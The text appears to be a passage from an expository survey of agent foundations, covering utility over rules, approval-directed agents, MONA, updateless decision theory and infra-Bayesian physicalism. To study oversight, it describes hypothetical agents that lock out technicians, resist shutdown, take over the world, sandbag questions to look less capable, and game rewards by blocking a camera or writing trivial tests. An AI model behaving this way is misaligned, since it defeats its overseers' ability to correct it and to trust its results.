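|---|---|---|
| **Chooses among actions** | Tends because the plant will then probably live | Locks the door so that no technician can change its rule |
| **Chooses among rules** | Adopts whichever rule gives the plant the best chance | Adopts "tend if clean, idle if salty" for its own sake |

Xu and Hubinger worry most about the robot that locks the door. They expect an agent of this kind to take over the world to secure the structure it wants, unless it cares only about the present step.

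The robot that adopts a rule for the plant's sake usually behaves like one that chooses actions for the plant's sake, because the best rule lists the best action for each memory state. Their behavior can differ if something else runs or predicts the same rule, such as an identical robot next door. Choosing a rule with its effects through such copies and predictors in mind resembles updateless decision theory. Xu and Hubinger leave these effects out of their model and consider how to include them an open problem.

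They also argue that a purely structural agent, which values its rule and chooses among rules, behaves like a much simpler one. Let decide* be the rule it ranks highest, and define a utility function over internal states and actions:

U(i, a) = 1 if decide*(i) = a, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximizes this function for the current step alone always outputs what decide* outputs. Conversely, given a short-sighted agent of this kind, we can define a utility function over rules that ranks that agent's rule highest. The two agents work differently inside but behave identically.

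The short-sightedness matters because if the robot also got 1 for every future act of tending, it would have a reason to protect its hose and its power supply. Similarly, Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent maximizing its total approval over time would resist being shut down, since it can't receive approval while it is off.

However, their construction preserves only the top of the ranking. Suppose the gardener mainly wants a consistent robot, so tending in both memory states has utility 1, idling in both has 0.8, and tending in only one has 0. The constructed function awards 1 for tending in either state, so both robots tend. If the hose jams whenever the water is salty, the robot that values rules idles in both states, for a utility of 0.8. The short-sighted robot still tends when the water is clean, for a utility of 0. Building a new function from the new best rule would restore the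 match, but separate scores for each output still couldn't express relations between outputs, such as consistency, as a utility function over rules can.

An embedded agent may also have trouble identifying which rule is its own. Xu and Hubinger note that if it begins to regard itself as the entire universe, a preference over its rule becomes a preference over world states, and the structural form loses any safety advantage.

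### Approval-directed agents

Utility functions over actions and over rules both require somebody to know which outputs are good. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed getting this knowledge from a human overseer while the agent operates. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

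Christiano calls the wider family "act-based" agents, which serve their users' short-term preferences about what to do next. He illustrates the range of possible preferences with a machine choosing a chess move. Its user may have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop), the game (winning), or what winning would bring. An act-based agent acts on the narrower preferences and leaves the broader ones to the user.

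In the greenhouse, a gardener who learns about the salt will start rating "idle" above "tend", and the robot will stop watering. The robot still doesn't need to value the plant, because the gardener does. But if the gardener doesn't know about the salt, the robot will go on tending even if it has detected the salt itself, unless it expects the gardener would work this out on reflection.

The ratings must also reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose the shed contains a spray that is harmless with probability 0.9 and otherwise kills the plant. Plain tending gives the plant a 0.9 chance of survival, and adding the spray raises this to 0.95 if the spray is harmless. The gardener knows whether it is harmless, but the robot doesn't. If she gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the robot expects a rating of 0.9 for spraying and 0.1 for plain tending, so it sprays.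 The plant then survives with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is lower than with plain tending. If she instead rates each action by the plant's chance of survival, the robot chooses plain tending.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, compares approval with the repair that keeps an agent from rewriting its utility function by scoring its plans with its present function. Similarly, an overseer who judges a plan to brainwash her before it is carried out will reject it. Byrnes, following Demski, sees two obstacles. A useful agent may have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation has to judge them in the overseer's place, and it may diverge from her. The imitation also knows no more than she does, so it can't judge a plan that depends on chemistry she has never heard of.

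Byrnes finds a human parallel in pride. A man who is proud of his honesty would love to be praised for it by someone he admires, but he won't trick that person into praising him, because he imagines how much the plan would appall them. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI design.

Xu and Hubinger are more critical of act-based agents. In their view, the agents on Christiano's scale all reason about the consequences of their actions and differ only in how far ahead they look, so even a short-sighted one would take over the world if it could do so fast enough. They would rather have the overseer approve a whole rule. A rule that openly manipulates her should get a low rating, but an unsafe rule could still look safe.

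### Approval in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the approval idea into a training method. It leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts, and maximizes only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state and its two current rewards, but no incentive to control any later state or reward. Under ordinary training, it has an incentive to control all of them.

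One of their experiments resembles the greenhouse. In a simple grid world, an agent earned reward for moving a block to a target in view of a camera. The designers wanted it to score with only one block. An agent trained in the ordinary way obstructed the camera and then scored twice, while the agent trained with approval scored once. In another experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with approval got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

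Approval must be based on the action itself, not on its observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the multi-step cheating could return. For example, a gardener who rates yesterday's action by looking at today's camera image gives the robot a reason to paste the photo again. The method also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as telling the overseer what she wants to hear.

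The method can also rule out good actions whose value an overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited damage, and developed it for much more capable ones.

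### The input distribution problem

A rule may give good outputs for some inputs and bad ones for others, so a utility function over rules needs some way to combine them. The obvious way is to average over the inputs, weighting each by its probability. Xu and Hubinger consider an agent that answers questions by imitating an ideal adviser, and score its rule by

the average distance between adviser(i) and decide(i), for inputs i drawn from a distribution P

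where a smaller distance is better. The trouble is that P depends on the agent. People ask a search engine the kinds of questions they expect it to answer.

Suppose the gardener also asks the robot questions about plants. It gets every easy question right, and half of the hard ones when it tries. If it tries, she comes to trust it, and half of her questions are hard. If it deliberately gets every hard question wrong, she mostly stops asking them, so only one in ten of her questions is hard.

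| | Questions fixed at half hard | Questions that respond to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tries its best | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fails hard questions on purpose | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The robot should try if the set of questions is fixed, but if the questions depend on its rule, it scores higher by hiding what it can do. Xu and Hubinger think this mainly makes an agent less useful, but they see a risk of deception if the agent believes its choice also determines what other instances of itself do.

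The measure of distance can also cause problems. Xu and Hubinger use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the adviser always answers "tend" and the robot answers "tend" 99% of the time and "flood the greenhouse" 1% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the penalty is tiny even though the robot's rule will eventually flood the greenhouse.

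Judging a rule by its worst input avoids the problem of the changing distribution. The robot that tries then scores 0.5 and the one that fails on purpose scores 0, whatever the gardener asks. But the ranking then depends entirely on the hardest question, which may never come up. Xu and Hubinger prefer an agent that treats the input in front of it as certain and decides only how to respond to it. They say they are confused about one consequence of this. A function that takes an internal state and returns a utility function over actions is mathematically the same as an ordinary utility function over internal states and actions, which lacks the safety they were hoping for.

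### Any behaviour maximizes something

The function that Xu and Hubinger build from decide* can be built from any rule at all, including a foolish one. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses nearly the same construction, with the agent's full history h in place of its internal state:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

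For any policy, there is a function under which that policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so whatever an agent does, it maximizes some function of this kind. For example, a robot that tends, pastes the photo and idles in a fixed rotation maximizes the function that rewards this rotation.

The construction needs a small change for an agent that can be switched off. Suppose the policy is to let a technician turn the robot off on day 3, which earns 3 points in total. If the robot locks the door on day 3 instead, it loses that day's point, but it can follow the policy for the next hundred days and earn 102. U must therefore return 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy, so that locking the door earns only 2.

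Shah disputes the claim that a highly intelligent agent must pursue goals in the world because it would otherwise violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Nearly all of these conditions concern lotteries, so they do not apply when an observer sees only which history an agent brings about in a deterministic world. The remaining condition is that preferences must not form a cycle, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the actual history above all the others.

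The constructed function has almost no content of its own. To write it down, we must already know what the agent does in every situation, so it can't help anyone predict the agent, and the agent can't use it to decide what to do. The agent always satisfies the function, because the function is defined from the agent's own behaviour. The gardener's approval takes the same kind of input but comes from somewhere other than the robot's behaviour, so the robot can fail to do what the gardener approves of.

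A utility function rules out more behavior when we restrict what it can depend on. Suppose a robot values only whether the plant is alive, and knows that the plant has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the robot tends it and 0.2 if the robot idles. The robot can't tend on Monday and idle on Tuesday in the same circumstances unless it is indifferent between a living plant and a dead one. If it values only single actions and is never indifferent between two of them, it can't vary its action at all. Kosoy prefers rewards that depend only on the state for the same reason.

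AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that a coherence argument can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without excluding any. This reply is compatible with Shah's point, but it needs a further premise about where agents come from. For example, if developers train systems by scoring the outcomes they achieve, a system that goes round in circles will score badly, even though some function over histories ranks that behaviour highest.

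### What a competent policy reveals

We can learn more from an agent's behaviour if we also know that the behaviour succeeds. Richens and colleagues proved that general agents must have learned a world model. Their theorem assumes only that the agent is good at a wide range of tasks, and nothing about its preferences or rationality.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The greenhouse would qualify if the robot could see whether the plant was alive and could replace dead plants. The agent is a deterministic rule that maps a goal and a history to an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at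 least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone with access to the agent's rule can then work out the probability P of each change of state to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true chance that a tended plant survives is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.14 when n is 11 and 0.045 when n is 101. With a large enough n, the estimate can be as accurate as we like even if the agent usually fails. Very rare events are an exception in practice, because the error can be large compared with P.

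The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it starts on. In the greenhouse, we could ask the robot to tend a hundred plants so that either at most k survive or more than k survive, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 99. We can infer the survival probability from the value of k at which it switches, which is close to 90.

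In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no limit on the error. Their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They proved a contrasting result for agents whose only goals must be reached immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, knowing its rule doesn't usefully narrow down the environment's probabilities. So an agent that cares only about its next output can act optimally without a world model. The robot with utility 1 for "tend" is even simpler, because its score doesn't depend on the environment at all.

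By contrast, a rule that gives good outputs for many long tasks has the probabilities implicit in it, even if the rule is just an enormous table, and whoever filled in the table needed to know them. Valuing outputs therefore doesn't remove the need for a world model if the agent is to be broadly competent. A designer or an overseer can do the modelling instead, but the resulting rule will still contain what they know.

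The theorem establishes more than the classical theorems that derive beliefs and utilities from choices. Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's approach might assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not be true. Their method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, because the agent could not succeed so widely without them. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows the information in any richer sense.

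For an embedded agent, the hardest assumption to meet is that it sees the complete state. The original theorem doesn't establish what an agent must learn about variables it can't observe, such as whether a plant behind a photo is alive. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state.

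## Valuing programs and what they compute

Suppose a robot next door looks after a second plant and runs the same code, so the two robots do the same thing whenever they receive the same input. A utility function over world states can include both plants, but neither robot can learn from a description of the greenhouses that its choice also determines what the other does. To choose well, each robot needs a model of where else its code is running.

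In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) treated the world as a program that runs the agent's code as one of its parts. The agent's preference ranks the ways that program could run. Dai's approach, which became known as updateless decision theory, combined ideas from an online forum, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's then unpublished timeless decision theory.

### Updateless decision theory

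The agent is a program S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned one output instead of another. Every program that calls S with input X would receive that output. Another program may be written differently but always return the same outputs as S, in which case the choice also affects anything that calls that program.

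The physical universe is one more program that calls S. The agent is usually unsure which program describes it, so the agent keeps a list of candidates P₁, P₂ and so on. Its utility function takes their execution histories as input, where an execution history is a step-by-step record of a program's run:

U: execution histories of P₁, P₂, … → real numbers

For each possible output Y, the agent forms probabilities P_Y for how the programs would run. It returns the Y with the highest value of

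Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …), summed over all lists of histories.

This looks like the ordinary expected utility rule, but part of the uncertainty is about mathematics. Each program's code is fixed, but the agent hasn't worked out what it does. Dai assigns this work to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and considers how to build one an open problem. Unlike a structural agent, this agent cares only about how the programs run and attaches no value to its own rule.

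The agent is called "updateless" because it keeps caring about possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. Dai illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that dismisses tails as impossible compares $0 with $100 and refuses. Dai's agent still cares about both runs of the program, the one with heads and the one with tails. Its expected wealth is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 if it pays and $100 if it refuses, so it pays.

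Many people find it strange to pay for the sake of an outcome that a coin toss has already ruled out. Whether paying is a mistake depends on what the agent's preference covers. If it covers only what can still happen, paying is a pure loss. If it covers every run of the program, the agent learns from seeing heads which run it is in, but it still values what happens in the other run.

An agent that doesn't update its beliefs can still respond to evidence as if it did, where that is needed. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and scores more for putting a high probability on the right colour. Each sequence of past draws is a different input. The best output for each input is a probability of red equal to the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, the same probability as an agent that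 updated its beliefs would give.

Dai also needs a way to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs, which he lists as a second open problem. In the greenhouse example, someone would have to specify which steps in the execution of a physics program amount to a living plant. The task grows as the list of programs gets longer, and Dai suggests that by default the list should cover all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that all of them physically exist.

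### Two robots and one water tank

The two robots now share a water tank, and each can water its plant heavily or lightly. The chance that a robot's own plant survives depends on both:

| | Other robot waters lightly | Other robot waters heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Waters lightly** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Waters heavily** | 0.95 | 0.2 |

A robot's own plant does better with heavy watering whatever the other robot does (0.95 against 0.8 in the first column, and 0.2 against 0.1 in the second). Heavy watering is therefore the dominant action, and the case is a prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends heavy watering because neither robot can affect the other's hose.

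But the two robots run the same program on the same input, "tank half full". Both plants survive with probability 0.2 if the program returns "heavy" and 0.8 if it returns "light". The cases with 0.95 and 0.1 are impossible because they require the program to return two different outputs on the same input. Dai's rule compares 0.8 with 0.2 and returns "light".

It makes no difference here whether the utility function counts the left plant, the right plant or both, because the plants always fare equally well. It can matter if the robots' inputs differ, for instance because each robot can read a label on its door. The program could then return "heavy" for the left door and "light" for the right one, which gives the left plant a 0.95 chance and the right plant 0.1. A utility function that counts only the left plant favours this mixed plan. If the utility function adds both plants' chances, light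 watering by both is still best, with a total of 1.6 against 1.05. The designer therefore has to decide whether "my plant" means a particular plant or whichever plant is in front of the robot running the code. Under the second reading, the two robots value different things even though they run the same code.

Dai's original rule also has a coordination problem when inputs differ, because it picks the output for each input separately. In February 2010 he revised the rule so that the agent chooses the outputs for all inputs together.

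The argument for light watering depends on there being only one program. A comment under Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If it is rational for the people to defect in such a game, they should presumably build AIs that defect too. Similarly, if two gardeners program their robots separately, each can reason that her code doesn't affect what the other writes. The case for light watering then depends on how closely the two gardeners' reasoning matches.

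### Preferences without an input

In the tank example, the world program can be very short:

    def greenhouse():
        left = robot()
        right = robot()
        return survival(left, right)

Here `survival` looks up the left plant's chance in the table. The program `greenhouse` takes no input, and neither does `robot`, so the code alone determines what each returns. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, calls these constant programs and argues that an agent can nonetheless control one. He and others came to treat such a program as the preference itself. As a type signature, it is unusual:

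U: no input → a real number

We can't rely on `robot()` to mark the input where the agent's choice enters, because we could paste the robot's code into both places, and no part of the resulting program would be labelled as the agent's action. The right-hand robot might also run a version that another programmer rewrote from scratch. A search for copies of the robot's code would miss this version, though it matters just as much if it always returns the same output. Nesov makes this point with a predictor whose program resembles the agent's only in its output. He concludes that the problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the action. The agent has to work this out from separate definitions of itself and of the thing it wants to control.

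Nesov argues that an agent still has something to decide even if its program's output is already determined, because the agent doesn't know the output and can make certain statements, such as "robot() = light", true by acting on them. The robot can use such a statement as a premise and see what follows.

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned this into an algorithm. The agent searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world program returns U". When the search ends, it finds the statement with the highest U and returns the corresponding A. The greenhouse robot finds two such statements:

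- If robot() = light, then greenhouse() = 0.8.
- If robot() = heavy, then greenhouse() = 0.2.

It returns "light". The premise of the second statement is therefore false, and the statement is true only because a false premise implies anything. The premise of the first statement is true because the robot made it so.

If the robot could prove early in the search that it won't return "heavy", it could also prove the absurd statement "if robot() = heavy, then greenhouse() = 1,000", because a false premise implies anything. The robot would then choose this statement over the others and return "heavy", contradicting what it had just proved. So if its system of reasoning is consistent, it can't find the first proof early enough to act on it. Slepnev's agent can know its own code perfectly and still treat its other actions as possible, because it can't prove beforehand which action it will take.

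Nesov discusses a further safeguard, in which the agent immediately performs any action it proves it won't perform. This guarantees that a consistent agent never proves an action impossible. It would prevent the problem from the first section, where the robot couldn't evaluate idling because it was certain it would tend the plant.

In a second post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov distinguishes the actual utility, which is a number such as 0.8, from the preference, which is the definition of that number. Only the definition is useful to the agent, because a robot told just that the answer is 0.8 would learn nothing about how to water. Given the definition, the robot can look for a function F such that F(the action it takes) provably equals the actual utility. F must also have a value the robot can prove for each alternative action. F is a utility function over actions,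 which the agent derives by reasoning and does not need to be given.

Nesov allows any set of axioms, not just a program, to define the utility, so a preference could concern structures that no computer can simulate exactly. The agent only needs to prove things about these structures.

Observations play a small part in this picture. In the discussion under *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov suggests that an agent can make one unconditional choice of a conditional plan, such as "water lightly if the tank is half full". Its later observations determine which part of the plan it carries out but never change what it wants. This suits an agent with a complete definition of its preference, but Nesov remarks that people may have to learn what they want.

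### Programs and the functions they compute

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and many programs can compute the same function. One robot might look up its answer in a stored table, while another reaches the same answer by simulating the growth of every leaf. Their execution histories differ, so Dai's preference can distinguish these robots, while a preference over functions can't. Someone who disliked detailed simulations of living things, or who wanted to save electricity, would need this distinction.

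The distinction is sharper for constant programs, where the function is a single number. A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that a preference ought to be a function, because an agent with limited time might prove different things about two programs that always agree. Nesov accepted this consequence, replying that what matters is how the program defines the number. Suppose one version of `greenhouse` is four lines long, and another hides the same lookup in a billion lines of fluid dynamics code. Both return the same number, but a robot that can search only short proofs may find the best action with the first version and fail with the second.

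It would help if the robot could recognize that the two versions are equivalent, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever returns "heavy". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result and then returns "heavy". The new program returns "heavy" exactly when Q stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every Q. The same construction works for other properties if we replace the last step with a program that has the property.

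The theorem rules out a general test for whether a program never overwaters, or for whether it always gives the same output as the robot's own code. A utility function that assigns 1 to every program with such a property is well defined, but no agent can evaluate it for every program. The robot also has no general method for finding everything in the world that shares its output.

The theorem doesn't cover every question about a program. A program's length depends only on its text, so the robot can measure it. The robot can also check whether a program returns "heavy" within a million steps by running it for that long. The theorem concerns all programs at once, so a particular case may be easy, as it is when two robots have identical code. It also doesn't strictly apply to machines with finite memory. A closed machine with n bits of memory must stop or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps,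 so in principle one could run it that long and observe the result. For a single kilobyte, however, that could mean 2⁸¹⁹² steps.

An agent therefore has to settle for partial methods, such as Slepnev's search for short proofs. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes giving an agent separate modules for two such methods. A "simulator" runs a program without input for up to L steps and either reports its value or leaves it unknown. A "correlator" looks for proofs of up to P steps that two programs always agree. A robot could use the simulator on its neighbour's code if the code runs quickly. If the code takes too long, the correlator might prove that it always agrees with the robot's own code, which is all the robot needs to know.

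If both methods fail, the robot can assign a probability p to the unproved statement that the neighbour's program gives the same output as its own. Suppose that the neighbour otherwise always waters lightly. Light watering is then worth 0.8, and heavy watering is worth 0.2p + 0.95(1 − p), so light watering is better when p exceeds 1/5. If the neighbour would otherwise always water heavily, the threshold falls to 1/7. The robot can therefore choose well even when it is far from sure that the programs match.

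Good probabilities for such statements don't guarantee good decisions. Here is an example from another comment on Slepnev's post, adapted to the tank. Suppose the robot is 99% confident of two statements, "if robot() = light, then greenhouse() = 0.1" and "if robot() = heavy, then greenhouse() = 0.2". It waters heavily and gets 0.2. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. The robot's beliefs were accurate, but light watering would have given 0.8. So if an agent is to make decisions this way using a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as logical induction, the method has to do more than avoid confidence in false statements.

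### Which computations the world runs

Dai's agent starts with a list of programs it cares about, one of which may be the physical world. This leaves open what it means for a physical world to run a program. A robot's processor presumably runs the watering program, but someone could also find a far-fetched interpretation under which moving dust runs it. In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a mathematical answer called infra-Bayesian physicalism.

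Kosoy and Appel were partly responding to a fault in agents like AIXI, which describe the world in terms of their own inputs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. An agent that describes the world in pixels needs only a few extra bits to write down the hypothesis "when all pixels are black, the laws of physics change", so it has to give that hypothesis significant probability. In the vocabulary of physics, a camera is a complicated arrangement of particles, and a law that made an exception for it would be extremely long. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that uses physical vocabulary and locates itself in the world by working out where its own program runs.

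An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses. It has no view about which distribution in the set is more likely, and it judges each policy by the worst expected result in the set. For example, the robot might believe only that the chance of the tank refilling overnight is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that if the true environment lies anywhere within the set, the agent is guaranteed at least the expected utility it calculated. This suits an embedded agent, which is too small to include an exact description of the world among its hypotheses.

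The theory begins with a finite set Γ (gamma) of computational universes. Each one lists a result for every computation under consideration, and most of the lists contain mistakes. In a toy version, two programs each return "light" or "heavy". The first controls our two robots, and the second is for a greenhouse that may never exist. Γ then has four members: (light, light), (light, heavy), (heavy, light) and (heavy, heavy).

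Next, consider everything that ever happens in the physical world, and ask which members of Γ are compatible with it. These form a subset of Γ, called α (alpha). The world instantiates a computation if every member of α gives the same result for it, so that the physical facts depend on that result:

| Members of α | What the physical facts settle |
|---|---|
| (light, light) | The output of both programs |
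| (light, light), (light, heavy) | The output of the first program only |
| (light, light), (heavy, heavy) | That the outputs match, but neither output |
| All four | Nothing about either program |

In the second row, the world runs the first program but not the second. The third row is an intermediate case, in which the world contains some information about a computation without running it in full.

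The agent's preference is a loss function, which works like a utility function except that lower values are better. It takes a pair as input, consisting of the correct computational universe γ and the set α:

L: pairs (γ, α) with γ in α → real numbers

In the toy example there are 32 such pairs. This domain doesn't include cameras or hoses, so two agents with completely different bodies can have the same preference. A designer who wants a machine to share a person's values could in principle copy the person's function into the machine.

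A preference about plants has to take the same form. Kosoy and Appel's examples are an agent that wants diamonds and one that wants gliders, which are moving patterns in the cellular automaton Game of Life. The designer chooses a theory that defines diamonds and writes a program that simulates it. A history with diamonds in it counts as real if the world instantiates the corresponding simulation. The same method could let the greenhouse robot value a living plant that it will never see again. Somebody still has to choose the theory that defines "plant", and Kosoy and Appel left open the case where that theory involves chance.

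### The bridge transform

To use such a loss function, the agent must turn beliefs about physics into beliefs about α. It starts with a joint belief about what programs return and the state of the physical world. The bridge transform turns this into a belief about what the programs return, which results the world settles, and the physical state.

The transform tests each possibility by keeping the physical state the same and replacing the correct results with any others that α allows. The agent's original belief must allow every combination produced this way. If it rules one out, the physical state gives more information about the programs than α does, and the transform rejects the possibility.

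If the watering program is the only one considered, Γ contains just "light" and "heavy". Suppose the tank ends up full after light watering and empty after heavy watering. One possibility is that the program returns "light", the tank is full, and α = {light, heavy}, which means the world doesn't run the program. Replacing "light" with "heavy" gives heavy watering with a full tank, which the robot's belief excludes, so the transform removes this possibility. If α = {light} instead, there is no other output to substitute, and the possibility remains. The robot therefore concludes that the world runs its program.

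The physical evidence is often less clear. Suppose we look only at one plant, which survives with probability 0.8 if the shared program returns "light" and 0.2 if it returns "heavy". The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Kosoy and Appel proved that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not being instantiated. If the plant's chances were the same in both cases, the overlap would be 1, and the plant would provide no evidence that anybody had run the program.

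The construction needs a set of distributions. An agent with a single distribution already has a definite expectation about every program's output, so the transform treats more or less every program as running. The agent can meaningfully ask whether the world runs a computation only if it can regard the computation's result as open.

When the agent evaluates a policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy, and takes the worst expected loss among them. Two robots with the same code don't need special treatment, because whether both plants get watered depends on the same result. Kosoy and Appel depart from the simplest updateless approach in one way, by requiring the program to match the policy on a given history only if the world really ran the program through the earlier steps of that history. Otherwise the agent would have to take into account copies that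 somebody had started up with false memories, and it could never learn anything, since learning requires trusting one's memory.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to a toy agent with a memory tape in a quantum world. The agent and its environment evolve together under the usual quantum laws, and the transform determines which copies of the agent the universe instantiates and what observations each copy has recorded.

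All this describes what an ideal agent would conclude. A real agent could not carry out the test directly and would need some shortcut, because even ten programs with two outputs each give 1,024 computational universes and 1,024¹⁰²⁴ ways of substituting one set of results for another.

### The monotonicity principle

The original transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Suppose a technician disconnects the hose, so that the tank stays full whatever the watering program returns. The possibility α = {light, heavy} now passes the test, as it should, but α = {light} also passes, because there is still nothing to substitute. Kosoy and Appel allowed this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small-scale process that does depend on the program.

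Combined with worst-case reasoning, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose the second program simulates an animal in pain, and the designer sets the loss to 1 if the world runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can never exclude the possibility that the simulation is running somewhere unnoticed, so its worst case is always 1. It behaves exactly as if it were indifferent to the simulation. In general, any loss function has the same effect as one that obeys the monotonicity principle:

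if α is a subset of β, then L(γ, α) ≤ L(γ, β)

A smaller set means the world settles more results, so in effect running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must value having both experiences at least as much as having either one, and having either one at least as much as having neither.

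It follows that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never be bad, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, nothing can be worse than death, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Extra copies of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel's own selfish loss function counts only the best-off copy, so two copies with losses of 0.05 and 0.9 would have an overall loss of 0.05, which is better than if both had 0.2. They describe this function as somewhat arbitrary, but any replacement within the original theory would also have to be monotonic.

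Human preferences don't seem to work like this. Most people can imagine a life or a world so miserable that it would be better if it had never existed. Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses to this conflict. People may not be perfect physicalists, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have made them so. A preference for death over torture may reflect some lingering belief that death might not be the end. We might also accept the principle, strange as it is, or conclude that something is wrong with the theory.

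They also argued that the practical damage might be small. A machine that applied the principle to a person's values would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but by then much would already have gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. The exception they mention is a machine seeking a compromise between users, which might give each a separate world, and one user's world could contain things that another finds appalling. These replies concern how often the error would matter, but they don't make the principle a better description of what people want.

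### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a version without the principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It replaces the original transform, now called liberal, with a conservative bridge transform. The conservative transform takes the possibilities the liberal one allows and keeps those in which the world settles as little as possible. It then adds whatever follows from these by substituting results, along with mixtures of them. In effect, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless its beliefs contain a reason it must be.

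With the hose disconnected, the liberal transform allowed both α = {light} and α = {light, heavy}. The conservative transform keeps only {light, heavy}, so the robot concludes that the tank provides no evidence that the program is running. With the hose connected, both transforms give the same answer as before. Assigning a loss of 1 if the animal is simulated and 0 if it isn't now has the intended effect, because the agent can believe that the simulation isn't running. Ogren also notes that a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to count only the best-off copy.

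The revision defines which beliefs about computation are acceptable. The correct results must always be compatible with α, and the agent can't be confident of a particular result unless the world instantiates the computation. For example, an agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 if nothing in the universe has ever depended on it. Ogren proves that the conservative transform produces only acceptable beliefs and can produce all of them. Mixing acceptable beliefs, or combining what they jointly rule out, gives another acceptable belief. The revision also gives the sensible result that if somebody will build the second greenhouse only if the first robot's program returns "light", then the world must be running that program.

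Evaluating these preferences can itself violate them. A robot that wants to prevent a certain computation could end up running it by working out its exact result. Ogren answers that the robot can estimate the result by cruder means, much as a person can conclude that an experience would be unpleasant without going through it. The robot has to run the whole computation only if it wants to know every detail.

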